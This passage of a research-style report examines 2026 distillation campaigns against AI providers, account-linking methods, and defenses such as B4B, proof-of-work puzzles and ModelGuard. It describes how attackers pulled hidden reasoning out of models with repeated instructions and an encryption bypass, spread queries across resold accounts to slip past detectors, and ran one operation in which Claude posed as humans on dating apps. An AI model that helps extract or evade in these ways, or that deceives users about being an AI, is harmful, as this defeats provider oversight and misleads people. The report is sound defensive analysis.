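The follow-up work has come closer to learning with errors, or LWE, a relative of LPN that uses larger numbers instead of bits. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Nigel Smart's prompting, uses the new methods to give a subexponential attack on a form of LWE whose equations have a regular structure. The attack depends on a theorem from the refutation and is not claimed to be practical. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (November 30, 2026) describes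 a quantum algorithm, found by Anthropic's AI, that solves structured versions of LWE far faster than anyone had expected, though its constants make it impractical. Neither result breaks Canetti and Karchmer's masks, which use random strings without such structure.

So the assumption still stands, but its age is only weak evidence that it will hold, since the Exponential Time Hypothesis lasted 27 years. Holmgren and Jawale's result would hold even if LPN were broken.

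### How far the results reach

These proofs all describe what happens as inputs get longer, and they give small models little protection. With *n*-bit inputs, a mask's picks and flips are 2*n* secret bits, of which only about 2√*n* are 1. A provider can guess that a random half of these bits are all 0, solve the *n* equations for the rest, and try again if the solution has too many ones. Each guess succeeds with probability about 2^(−2√*n*). This takes about 10¹⁹ attempts per masked query for 1,000-bit inputs, but only about 300 million for 200-bit inputs, which is easy for an ordinary computer.

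The theorem's model of normal traffic is a bigger limitation. The attacker hides among clients who send random inputs, so the monitor has to let such clients through. Real customers of an image classifier send photographs, so a provider could refuse every image of random static without losing a customer, and this would also block the masked queries. Karchmer extended the attack to traffic in which each bit has its own probability of being 1, but only for models that depend on very few of their inputs. The extension also requires the bits to be independent, and neighboring pixels in a photograph are not.

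The proofs also do not cover the models that companies sell. The mathematical structure of parities and small decision trees lets the attacker remove a mask from an answer, but no one has shown how to do this for a large neural network. Anand and colleagues, including Karchmer, wrote in 2025 that covert learning had not seen much progress in new algorithms, and suggested that its strict definition and its need for hardness assumptions might be the reason.

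Showing that an attacker can hide the extraction of a large language model would require constructing prompts that no efficient monitor can distinguish from those of the service's customers, and proving that the answers still reveal what the attacker wanted to know. The number of prompts would matter as much as the disguise. If disguising the prompts multiplied their number by 10,000, as it does in the 1,000-bit example, an ordinary cap would stop most attackers. No comparable theorem exists for evasion attacks. Hooda and colleagues bounded how well similarity detectors can work, but their bound gives little information at the noise levels that real attacks use.

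To prove its model safe, a provider would have to show that any client who passes the monitor learns no more than an ordinary customer would, and that no one can copy the model from ordinary customers' questions and answers. Karchmer's framework gives provable security when both conditions hold, with the second taken as a hardness assumption.

Attackers probably don't need unusual queries to copy a language model, since they can distill it from its answers to ordinary prompts. Canetti and Karchmer call covert learning trivial in such cases, because the attacker has nothing to disguise. In the sample-size calculation for per-account detectors, the difference *d* between attack queries and honest ones is then zero, so no number of queries is enough to tell them apart.

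## Distillation campaigns of 2026 and how providers link accounts

When someone distills a language model from its answers to ordinary questions, no single query may give any sign of it. The provider then has to rely on the number of queries and on links between the accounts that send them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US government described large campaigns of this kind against American models (a campaign is everything one attacker does across all accounts), and attributed most of them to Chinese companies. Nearly all the public information comes from the accusers. The companies among them compete with those they accuse, and have published totals and conclusions but little of the evidence.

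### The accusations

Anthropic published the first of its reports, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, in February 2026. The company accused three Chinese developers of copying abilities of its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which produced more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of one query and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

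Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers. One reseller network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. To work out who was behind the queries, Anthropic compared network addresses, servers and request metadata (the technical details sent with a query). It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

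In June, Anthropic told US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren about a larger campaign. It said that people linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026).

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported a much higher count for Alibaba of over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The June and September counts cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added. They are also hard to reconcile, since the June count averages 640,000 exchanges a day and the September count 1.6 million. Either the traffic grew several times over during the summer, or Anthropic later found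 Alibaba traffic that it had missed in June.

The September report also covers smaller campaigns by Moonshot, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and the phone maker Xiaomi. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it had reported in February.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a campaign with far fewer queries per account. The attackers wanted the model's hidden reasoning, which it writes before its answer and which users normally see only in summary. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that low-level activity began on July 1 and that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests of the same pattern from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the campaign down.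 OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but could not tell whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution.

Google also had a case in February, in which a single distillation campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

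The table compares the campaigns for which the accuser gave both a number of accounts and a number of exchanges:

| Accuser | Accused | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | not given | 24,000 | 16 million | 670 |
| Anthropic, June | People linked to Alibaba | 45 days | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 1,150 |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 56 |
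| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | 770,000 | 2,800 |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days | 1,500 | 400,000 | 270 |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot, for a core cluster | 2 days | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

The Zhipu row includes only exchanges that passed through one pipeline for extracting reasoning. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days but did not say whether they all came from those 273 accounts.

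China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations on September 9, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article contains no reply. The Taiwanese report mentions that Alibaba is contesting its place on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties, but includes no response from Alibaba to the distillation charge.

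### What the averages imply for per-account limits

An account that sends 670 queries is far below the caps that providers publish. Even at ten cents a query, it spends $67, while Anthropic's lowest tier allows $500 a month. The average Alibaba-linked account in the June figures sent 26 queries a day, fewer than many people send a chatbot and far fewer than a programmer's AI agent sends in an hour.

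Only a drastic cap would affect these accounts. With a limit of 100 queries per account, the 28.8 million exchanges would have required 288,000 accounts, over 11 times as many as Anthropic counted. At $1 per account, the extra accounts would add $263,000 to the $288,000 that the queries cost at one cent each, nearly doubling the bill. But the same limit would cut off most paying customers within days. In OpenAI's case, no cap could work, because the average account sent only two matching requests a day.

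Caps may have mattered more at the peak of the Alibaba campaign, when 3,500 accounts made three million exchanges a day. That is about 860 per account per day, or 26,000 a month. At one cent per exchange, an account would spend about $260 a month, and at two cents it would pass the $500 cap. Long answers from Claude's larger models can cost more than two cents, so some accounts probably ran into limits, unless they were on higher tiers or used stolen credentials.

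Splitting also didn't put the accounts out of reach of per-account detectors. By the earlier formula, a detector needs about 22.4/*d*² queries from an account, where *d* is the difference between attack queries and honest ones. With 670 queries from an account, a difference of 0.18 is enough, and with 1,150 it is 0.14. Both are small differences, and a fixed instruction that recurs in every prompt would produce a much larger one. Four queries would require a difference of 2.4, which only a very conspicuous request could produce. (OpenAI's detectors had such a request to look for, since the attackers kept asking the model to write out encrypted reasoning.)

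These calculations assume that every query from an account belongs to the attack. If only one in ten does, the differences needed are ten times as large (1.8 and 1.4), and a per-account detector would probably fail. The averages also hide wide variation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February report came from hundreds of accounts, so each sent at least 3,400 on average, about five times the average for the three companies combined.

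It is also unclear to what extent the attackers chose these averages. An account that lasted for 670 queries may have belonged to someone who limited its use to avoid notice, or to someone who used it at full speed until Anthropic banned it. In the second case, if an identity costs $1, it adds 0.15 cents to the price of each query.

### Routes around a provider's restrictions

On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI jointly warned American AI companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

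According to the agencies, the companies spread their queries over several routes. Some queries go directly to the developer's own API. Others go through cloud companies that offer the same models, or through aggregators, which give access to many developers' models over one connection and automatically obscure the details of the user who sent a query. The Chinese companies also use reseller proxies, known in the trade as "transfer stations", which sell access through accounts they control. If a provider blocks one route, the attackers' software switches to another without human help.

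Another method is to buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share each one among several developers. This reverses the Sybil attack, because many people use one account. It saves money because the group uses the plan's whole allowance. The agencies therefore advise providers to look for accounts with high usage for what they pay, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and traffic on the scale of a whole company. Honest heavy users will also match some of these descriptions.

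The agencies did not publish their evidence, and one claim in the advisory cannot be correct. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but these models came out in August and September 2025. The passage may combine events from several periods. This error does not undermine the advisory's description of the access routes, which agrees with what Anthropic reports from its own logs.

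Some Chinese companies also have legal access. 台灣產經新聞網 cites a July *Financial Times* article in which OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sold AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic bars subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are. Proof that a query came from Alibaba would therefore be grounds for a ban at Anthropic, but not necessarily at OpenAI or Google.

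### How a reseller's customers hide a campaign

A reseller proxy sends its customers' requests through a pool of accounts. If it distributes them evenly, each account gets a small share of each customer's traffic, whether the customer is a student, a programmer or a company collecting training data. No account specializes in distillation, so an investigator who examines one sees an ordinary mixture of requests.

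This is the filler strategy from the section on per-account detectors, except that the filler is now real queries from people who pay for them. If a network has 20,000 accounts that each send 670 queries, and a tenth of each account's queries belong to a distillation campaign, a detector with *d* at 0.5 has almost no chance of detecting the campaign from a single account, because it needs about 9,000 queries. But the accounts send 13.4 million queries in total, which is enough for the detector to detect an attack share of 0.3 percent.

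That calculation overstates the detector's ability, because a reseller's ordinary customers differ from the provider's other customers. They may live in other countries, write in other languages and use different software. With 13 million queries, even harmless differences like these are statistically unmistakable. The test would flag the network as unusual without showing that anyone was distilling the model. Anthropic can act on that flag alone, because unauthorized resale already breaks its terms.

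The reseller networks also serve other kinds of customers. In 2026, one was a Chinese studio that ran dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people, while telling users that everyone they met was human. According to Anthropic, most of the studio's accounts belonged to reseller networks. Several AI companies may also share a reseller. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, and some of the accounts involved had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A count of "Alibaba's accounts" may therefore include accounts that also served other companies.

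Some campaigns need no artificial queries. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude, shown those users Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

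In these cases, the questions come from real users, so the difference *d* between the attacker's queries and honest ones is close to zero. Someone who buys finished transcripts doesn't need an account. The campaigns that Anthropic caught usually added something to the users' questions. Alibaba's software, for example, added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A lab that wanted only the answers could omit this instruction.

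### Linking accounts step by step

Since one account tells a provider so little, the provider tries to infer which accounts have the same controller. This is account linking. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their methods in detail, but the signals they mention fit a general procedure:

1. The provider records identifying details for each account, such as the payment card, network addresses, email domain, client software, times of activity and recurring wording in prompts.
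2. It looks for pairs of accounts that match on these details, and gives more weight to a match that would rarely happen by chance. Two accounts that pay with the same card are much more likely to be connected than two that use the same web browser.
3. It links the pairs whose matches add up to strong evidence.
4. It collects linked accounts into groups.
5. It examines the queries of each group as if one account had sent them all.
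6. If the group breaks the rules, the provider acts against all its accounts together.

Anthropic observed identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across DeepSeek's accounts, which suggested that software was distributing the work among them. Similar prompts can also link accounts. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide complete reasoning. One such prompt is innocuous, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A repeated instruction serves the same purpose for text as the near-identical images that Blacklight looks for.

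The second and third steps are harder than they look, because of the number of pairs. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and an attacker controls 20,000 of them. The accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, and in only 200 million of these do both accounts belong to the attacker. Suppose also that the attacker's accounts always match one another on a certain signal, while two unrelated accounts match by chance one time in 1,000. The table shows what happens if the provider links accounts that match on one, two or three independent signals of this kind:

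| Signals that must match | Pairs linked by chance | Chance links per account | Honest customers linked to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 billion | 10,000 | nearly all |
| 2 | 50 million | 10 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 200 |

With two signals, four out of five linked pairs are real, but each account has ten false links on average. If the provider forms groups by following links from one account to the next, almost all 10 million customers end up in a single group. With three signals, the attacker's group stays separate from nearly all customers but still includes about 200 honest ones. The provider can remove them by requiring every member to have links to at least two others in the group, which honest customers would almost never have by chance.

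The attacker can also make the accounts match less often. The first pool in the Alibaba campaign used residential proxies (which route traffic through home internet connections), disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. A large pool is still hard to conceal. If the attacker's accounts match on each of the three signals only one time in ten, one pair in 1,000 is linked, and each of the 20,000 accounts has about 20 true links, easily enough to connect nearly all of them. The attacker does better by dividing the accounts into small cells that share nothing, so that finding one cell does not lead to the next. Alibaba's second pool had much the same effect, since it still worked after Anthropic banned the first.

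The weakest assumption in the table is that chance matches are independent. Innocent colleagues in an office may share a network, a company card, working hours and software, and so match on everything. Honest customers who use the same cheap VPN as a reseller will also match many of its accounts at once, and requiring two links would not protect them. Stolen keys cause a different error, because they lead an investigator to the victim's payment details. Anthropic says resellers often use keys stolen from legitimate companies.

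If a provider links accounts correctly, the per-account methods become useful again. In OpenAI's case, 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 matching requests, an average of four each, so a detector that needs 90 queries could get them from about 23 linked accounts. A provider could also give each group one budget, which would bring the number of accounts *k* back to 1 for any attacker whose accounts it had found.

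### Research on synchronized accounts and friendship graphs

Social networks worked on the same problem earlier, because sellers of fake likes and followers also control many accounts. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system Facebook used to find accounts acting in sync. Strangers rarely like the same pages at nearly the same times week after week, but accounts controlled by one program often do.

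SynchroTrap records each action with the account, the time and the object, such as a page or a network address. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions they performed, counting each match once. If each account performed ten actions and eight match, the similarity is 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. SynchroTrap then links accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and looks for large groups. In one month, it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram.

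On a prediction API, the object could be a network address, a fixed instruction in the prompt or a particular model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many customers try a new model on its first day, so the switch alone is weak evidence, but accounts that switched at the same hour and shared other signals would stand out.

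Attackers can disguise timing more easily in distillation than on a social network. Someone selling followers has to make many accounts follow the same customer. A distiller can send different prompts from every account at random times, because none of the queries depends on another. This slows the attacker somewhat, but an account that sends 26 queries a day has plenty of time to spread them out.

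Other research tried to detect Sybil accounts from their friendships. An attacker can create any number of accounts and make them friends with one another, but has to persuade real people to accept their requests. Researchers therefore expected fake accounts to form a dense cluster with few connections to real users, and designed algorithms to find the sparse boundary between the two groups.

Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, tested the expectation that fake accounts cluster together, using data from Renren, then a large Chinese social network. They studied over 100,000 Sybil accounts that their own detectors had found and 560,000 that Renren had caught. Only a small fraction were friends with another Sybil, and most of those friendships were accidental. The Sybils had sent friend requests to real people and blended in among them, so a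 search for clusters of fakes would have missed most of them.

Customers of a prediction API don't add each other as friends, so the provider cannot use that method. It can run similar algorithms on a graph that links accounts by shared cards, addresses and prompts. The Renren result is a warning here too, because attackers connect their accounts only when they gain from it or cannot avoid it. A shared payment card saves money and effort, but an attacker who finds that it leads to bans will stop using one. Signals that come from the campaign's purpose last longer, such as the need to ask for the same kind of answer many thousands of times.

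### What the ban figures leave out

Both companies now act against groups. Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organization, then acts against everything it can connect to that organization, rather than banning a reseller's accounts one at a time. Anthropic may demand proof of identity before closing an account if the evidence points to resale or to a country where it doesn't offer its service.

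OpenAI published an enforcement figure in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20. According to a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week through this enforcement, and the number rose sharply over the summer. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 wrote in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that if OpenAI exposes one account in a network, the others are banned too. It described this with an old Chinese legal term for punishing people for the offenses of their relatives or neighbors.

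The number of bans is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts attackers hold. If they hold 20,000 and OpenAI bans 10,000 a week, an account lasts about two weeks. At 26 queries a day, it sends about 360 queries before the ban, so an identity cost of $1 adds about 0.3 cents per query. If attackers hold 200,000 accounts, the same number of bans lets an account last about 20 weeks, and the added cost falls to about 0.03 cents per query. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many accounts it misses. The rise in bans over the summer could mean that its detection improved or that it had more attackers to detect. The July campaign alone, with 15,000 suspicious users, would be enough to explain a week with unusually many bans.

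A provider could estimate how many attacker accounts it missed by comparing two detectors that use different signals. Suppose one flags 8,000 accounts from payment data, another flags 6,000 from prompt patterns, and 4,000 appear on both lists. The payment detector caught two-thirds of the accounts that the prompt detector flagged. If the detectors are independent, it also caught about two-thirds of all attacker accounts, which puts the total at about 12,000. The two lists together contain 10,000, so both detectors missed about 2,000. This estimate is too low if the same careful attackers avoid both detectors, which is quite likely.

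The figures also don't include wrongly linked customers. If one ban in 100 is a mistake, 10,000 bans a week close the accounts of 100 honest customers. The nearest published figure is for blocked requests. In October, Anthropic introduced new classifiers to stop the extraction of hidden reasoning, and according to 日本時事新聞, it said that they wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. A blocked request harms a customer much less than a closed account. OpenAI's November document doesn't give a rate of mistaken blocks even for requests.

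How quickly attackers replace banned accounts is also uncertain. In its February post, Anthropic says only that a new account takes the place of each banned one. The legal and policy site Just Security put the delay at hours, but that detail isn't in Anthropic's post. Attackers may already have replacements ready. Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when it lost the first. An attacker with enough accounts in reserve loses the money spent on the banned ones but little time. Zhipu did change its plans, but in response to a different defense. It had wanted to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, and when the model's safeguards degraded the results, it turned instead to an older Claude model and a competitor's model.

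### Sharing signals between companies

Zhipu's switch also shows that one provider may see only part of an operation. Zhipu collected answers from another American company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic saw the grading and the other company saw the questions, so neither company's logs alone would have shown the whole purpose.

The three agencies recommend that model developers, cloud companies and aggregators compare their observations, because a campaign spread across all of them may look small to each one. When a query arrives through a cloud company, the developer sees the prompt, but the cloud company probably holds the customer's payment details and network address. The two firms have to exchange information to link the customer's cloud account with an account on the developer's own service.

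Providers already share some information about distillation. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperate on detecting distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft. OpenAI gave the forum information about the July campaign and said that the weakness its attackers had used also existed in other companies' models. Such a warning helps recipients at once, because they can fix the weakness without knowing anything about the accounts.

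Sharing information about accounts is more delicate. A network address from a residential proxy may belong to a household that has nothing to do with the attack, and a list of such addresses goes out of date as the proxies rotate. Payment cards are better evidence, but companies cannot simply share card numbers. Hashing the numbers does not protect them, because there are few enough possible card numbers that a recipient could hash every number from a given bank and look for matches. Companies could instead use private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing anything about the others.

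Competition law may also discourage providers from sharing information. *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, a news item on the site The Slop, cites people familiar with the talks who said the companies were unsure how much they could share under antitrust guidance and wanted the government to clarify it. The report is thinly sourced, but the concern is plausible because companies that agree on which customers to refuse could be accused of a boycott.

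Even with clear legal rules, companies do not forbid the same things. An indicator that an account is controlled by Alibaba would justify a ban at one company, while another would treat the account as a paying customer. Their rules on resale have become more similar. Since November 20, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for any service that connects third parties directly to its models, though developers may still build the models into their own apps. An unapproved reseller now breaks the rules at both OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever its customers are doing, so the two companies could share signs of resale without first agreeing on which customers were distilling a model.

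## Making answers harder to combine or less useful to copy

The limits and detectors described so far act on accounts and queries, but a provider can also change the answers. An attacker with many accounts needs answers that can be combined and are worth training on. A provider can try to remove either property without identifying the attacker.

### Answers that differ from account to account

Some companies sell access to encoders, which turn an image into a long list of numbers, as the encoder in Chen and colleagues' detector does. Customers use the lists to train small classifiers of their own. A customer with one task sends one kind of image, and the resulting lists fill a small region of the space of possible lists. Someone copying the whole encoder needs lists from every region. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, built a defense on this difference:

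1. B4B divides the space of possible lists into 4,096 buckets, so that similar lists fall into the same bucket. For each account, it tracks *E*, the share of buckets that the account's answers have filled.
2. It adds random noise to each answer, and the noise grows steeply with *E*. With the researchers' settings, its standard deviation is 10⁻⁶ × (10^(7.5*E*) − 1), which is about 0.0002 when *E* is 30 percent, 0.03 at 60 percent and 1 at 80 percent.
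3. It gives every account its own secret transformation of the lists, for example by shuffling the numbers or multiplying each list by a random matrix.

Customers' classifiers do no better than guessing once the noise reaches about 0.5. In the researchers' tests, 50,000 queries for an honest task filled less than 30 percent of the buckets, while 100,000 queries using varied ImageNet photographs filled about 80 percent.

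The transformation is meant to stop Sybil attackers, who could otherwise send a different kind of picture from each account, keep every account's coverage low and pool the answers. Lists from the same account are consistent with one another, so an honest customer's classifier learns from them as well as before, but lists from different accounts do not match. An attacker can still send the same images from two accounts and learn to translate one set of lists into the other.

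To test the defense, the researchers let attackers copy an encoder with ImageNet photographs and then build a CIFAR-10 classifier on the copy. The table shows that classifier's accuracy, where guessing would give 10 percent:

| Client | Queries | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer using the original encoder | Own images | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Attacker, 1 account | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
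| Attacker, 1 account | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Attacker, 2 accounts | 50,000 each | not tested | 39.6% |
| Attacker, 4 accounts | 25,000 each | not tested | 34.0% |
| Attacker, 6 accounts | 16,700 each | not tested | 26.6% |

Honest customers lost less than one percentage point on each of the four tasks tested. An attacker with one account does best to stop early, since further queries only add noise. A second account improved the copy by about four points, but adding more made it worse. Dubiński and colleagues found that with ten accounts, the translation left no usable data.

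That last result depends on the set-up. The researchers held the total at 100,000 queries, and translating between two accounts took 10,000 shared images. If every account needs that many, five accounts with 20,000 queries each use half of them on shared images, and ten accounts with 10,000 each use them all. An attacker who could pay for a larger total would have queries left for other images.

The transformation raises the identity cost in the formula, because each new account first has to repeat queries whose answers the attacker already has. At one cent per query, 10,000 repeated queries add $100 to an account that might otherwise cost $1.

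A careful attacker could probably manage with fewer shared images. The transformation in the main experiment was affine, meaning it multiplies a list by a matrix and adds constants, and the translation between two such accounts is affine too. The encoder returned 2,048 numbers per image, so without noise 2,049 shared images would determine the translation exactly, by the same counting used to recover a linear model. Even if each of these images filled a different bucket, coverage would be 50 percent and the noise only about 0.006. The attacker would need some extra images to average out this noise, but the extra cost might be closer to $20 than $100. The researchers also tried turning each list into a string of bits, which was the hardest transformation to undo but lowered honest customers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points.

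B4B's coverage measure also assumes that honest customers have narrow tasks. A photo archive that sends pictures of many different subjects would fill the buckets about as fast as an attacker. The provider can only scramble answers that people don't need to read, such as lists of numbers, which are just as useful after a consistent shuffle. A label or a paragraph of text has to mean the same thing to every customer, so a prediction API that returns either cannot give each account its own version.

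### Puzzles that get harder as an account learns more

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, leave the answers intact but make the client work for them. They use computational puzzles, as Douceur did, but set one for each batch of queries instead of one for each identity:

1. The provider estimates how much an answer reveals about the training data. It trains 50 to 250 extra models, called teachers, and lets them vote on the label. A unanimous vote reveals little, and a divided one reveals more.
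2. It adds the estimate to the account's running total.
3. It compares this total with the total an honest customer would have after the same number of queries. If the difference is *x*, the puzzle should take a time proportional to 1.0075^*x*.
4. It sends the client a string. The client has to find an ending for it that makes the string's hash begin with a certain number of zero bits. With *k* zero bits this takes 2^*k* attempts on average, while the provider can check the solution with a single hash.
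5. Once the client has solved the puzzle, the provider releases the answers.

The researchers ran several extraction attacks on three image classifiers and measured how much longer the queries took with the puzzles. The last column shows how accurate the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier was:

| Client | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of CIFAR-10 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
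| Honest customer | 1.1 times | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 65.7% |
| Attacker with realistic images (MixMatch) | 1.1 times | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 91.7% |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs (Knockoff Nets) | 289 times | 40 times | 161 times | 64.0% |
| Attacker with generated images (data-free) | 19 times | 5 times | 9 times | 87.2% |

The two middle rows show the main weakness, which is that the puzzles slow down only attackers whose images differ from the kind the classifier was built for. The MixMatch attacker sent 8,000 images of the right kind, trained on the answers together with unlabeled images, and made the best copy while doing no more puzzle work than an honest customer.

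The extra work also costs the attacker little money. On CIFAR-10, the Knockoff Nets attacker sent 9,000 queries and needed 23,921 seconds (6.6 hours). At ten cents an hour for a processor, the extra work would cost about 66 cents, compared with $90 for the queries themselves at one cent each. Renting more processors would shorten the wait.

Splitting the queries weakens the puzzles further, because each new account starts with a running total of zero. On the digit classifier, the Knockoff Nets attacker's total was 5,301 after 10,000 queries, and the honest customer's was 2,576, so *x* grew by about 0.27 per query. If the attacker sends 1,000 queries from each of ten accounts, *x* reaches about 270 on each, and the factor 1.0075^*x* is about 7.7 at most. With 100 queries from each of 100 accounts, it never exceeds 1.2. (For a single account the formula would give a factor of several hundred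 million, far beyond the measured slowdown, so the experiment presumably capped the difficulty.)

Dziedzic and colleagues reply that an attacker with many accounts still has to solve the puzzles for each one. They also propose a version that keeps no running totals and sets each puzzle's difficulty by how much that one answer reveals, so the number of accounts would not matter. They leave building and testing this version to future work.

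Their measurements suggest that it would be much weaker. On CIFAR-10, a Knockoff Nets query revealed on average only 18 percent more than an honest one, and on the other two classifiers it revealed about twice as much as an honest one. The slowdowns of 40 to 289 times came from letting these differences accumulate on one account. A puzzle whose difficulty rose steeply with a single query's estimate would widen the gap, but honest customers would have to do much more computation for any unusual image.

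In a blog post about the method, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot suggest that a provider could charge money for the information revealed instead of setting puzzles. If the charge depended only on the individual query, splitting queries across accounts would save nothing. Of the prices considered so far, only the flat price per query shares this property. But an attacker with realistic images would still pay the same as everyone else.

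### Altered scores

An attacker trying to copy a classifier can learn more from its confidence scores than from the top label alone. Many defenses therefore distort the scores while keeping the label. If the distortion is random, an attacker can send the same query many times, from one account or several, and average out the distortion. If it follows a fixed rule, an attacker who knows the rule can try to reverse it.

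The stronger version of ModelGuard, by Tang and colleagues, addresses both problems by giving many different queries the same answer. For each label, it keeps an ordered list of the score lists it has returned before. When a query arrives, it calculates the true scores and returns the first stored score list whose total difference from them across all labels is at most a set amount. If there is none, it returns the true scores and adds them to the end of the ordered list.

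ModelGuard returns the first match in its list, so the same query always gets the same answer. If it returned the closest match instead, a repeated query could get a new answer after the list had grown, and the change would let the attacker estimate the true scores.

The researchers assumed an attacker with unlimited queries who knew exactly how the defense worked. They ran twelve combinations of query and training methods against each defense and reported the most successful one. The attackers sent up to 50,000 photographs, and the largest allowed distortion was 1.0 on a scale that ends at 2.0:

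| Data the classifier was trained on | Original's accuracy | Best copy, no defense | Best copy, label only | Best copy, ModelGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR100 (small photographs) | 75.1% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 59.7% |

Three earlier defenses that distort scores did almost nothing here. On Caltech256, the best copy still reached about 82.8 percent with any of them in place. ModelGuard protected the model about as well as returning only the label, and it still gives approximate scores to customers who need them.

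Extra accounts do not help an attacker against such a rule, because every account gets the same answer to the same query and the tests already allowed unlimited queries. But the protection is modest, since the copy was still about 88 percent as accurate as the original on Caltech256.

A provider could distort answers much more if it did so only for accounts it suspected of copying, as Juuti and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. Like other per-account detection, this may miss an attacker who spreads queries thinly across many accounts. An attacker could also send the same images from two accounts, and any difference in the labels would show that the provider was falsifying answers to one of them. With a language model, this comparison would take many more queries because answers normally vary from one attempt to the next.

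Wrong answers also do more harm than refusals when the provider mistakenly suspects a legitimate account. A customer who gets an error message can complain or go elsewhere, but one who unknowingly receives worse answers may build a product on them.

### Withholding a language model's reasoning

A provider can also withhold part of the answer, most importantly a language model's hidden reasoning. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum describes copying this reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of distillation.

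Anthropic measured how much access to a model's full reasoning helps someone copy it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while a model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent.

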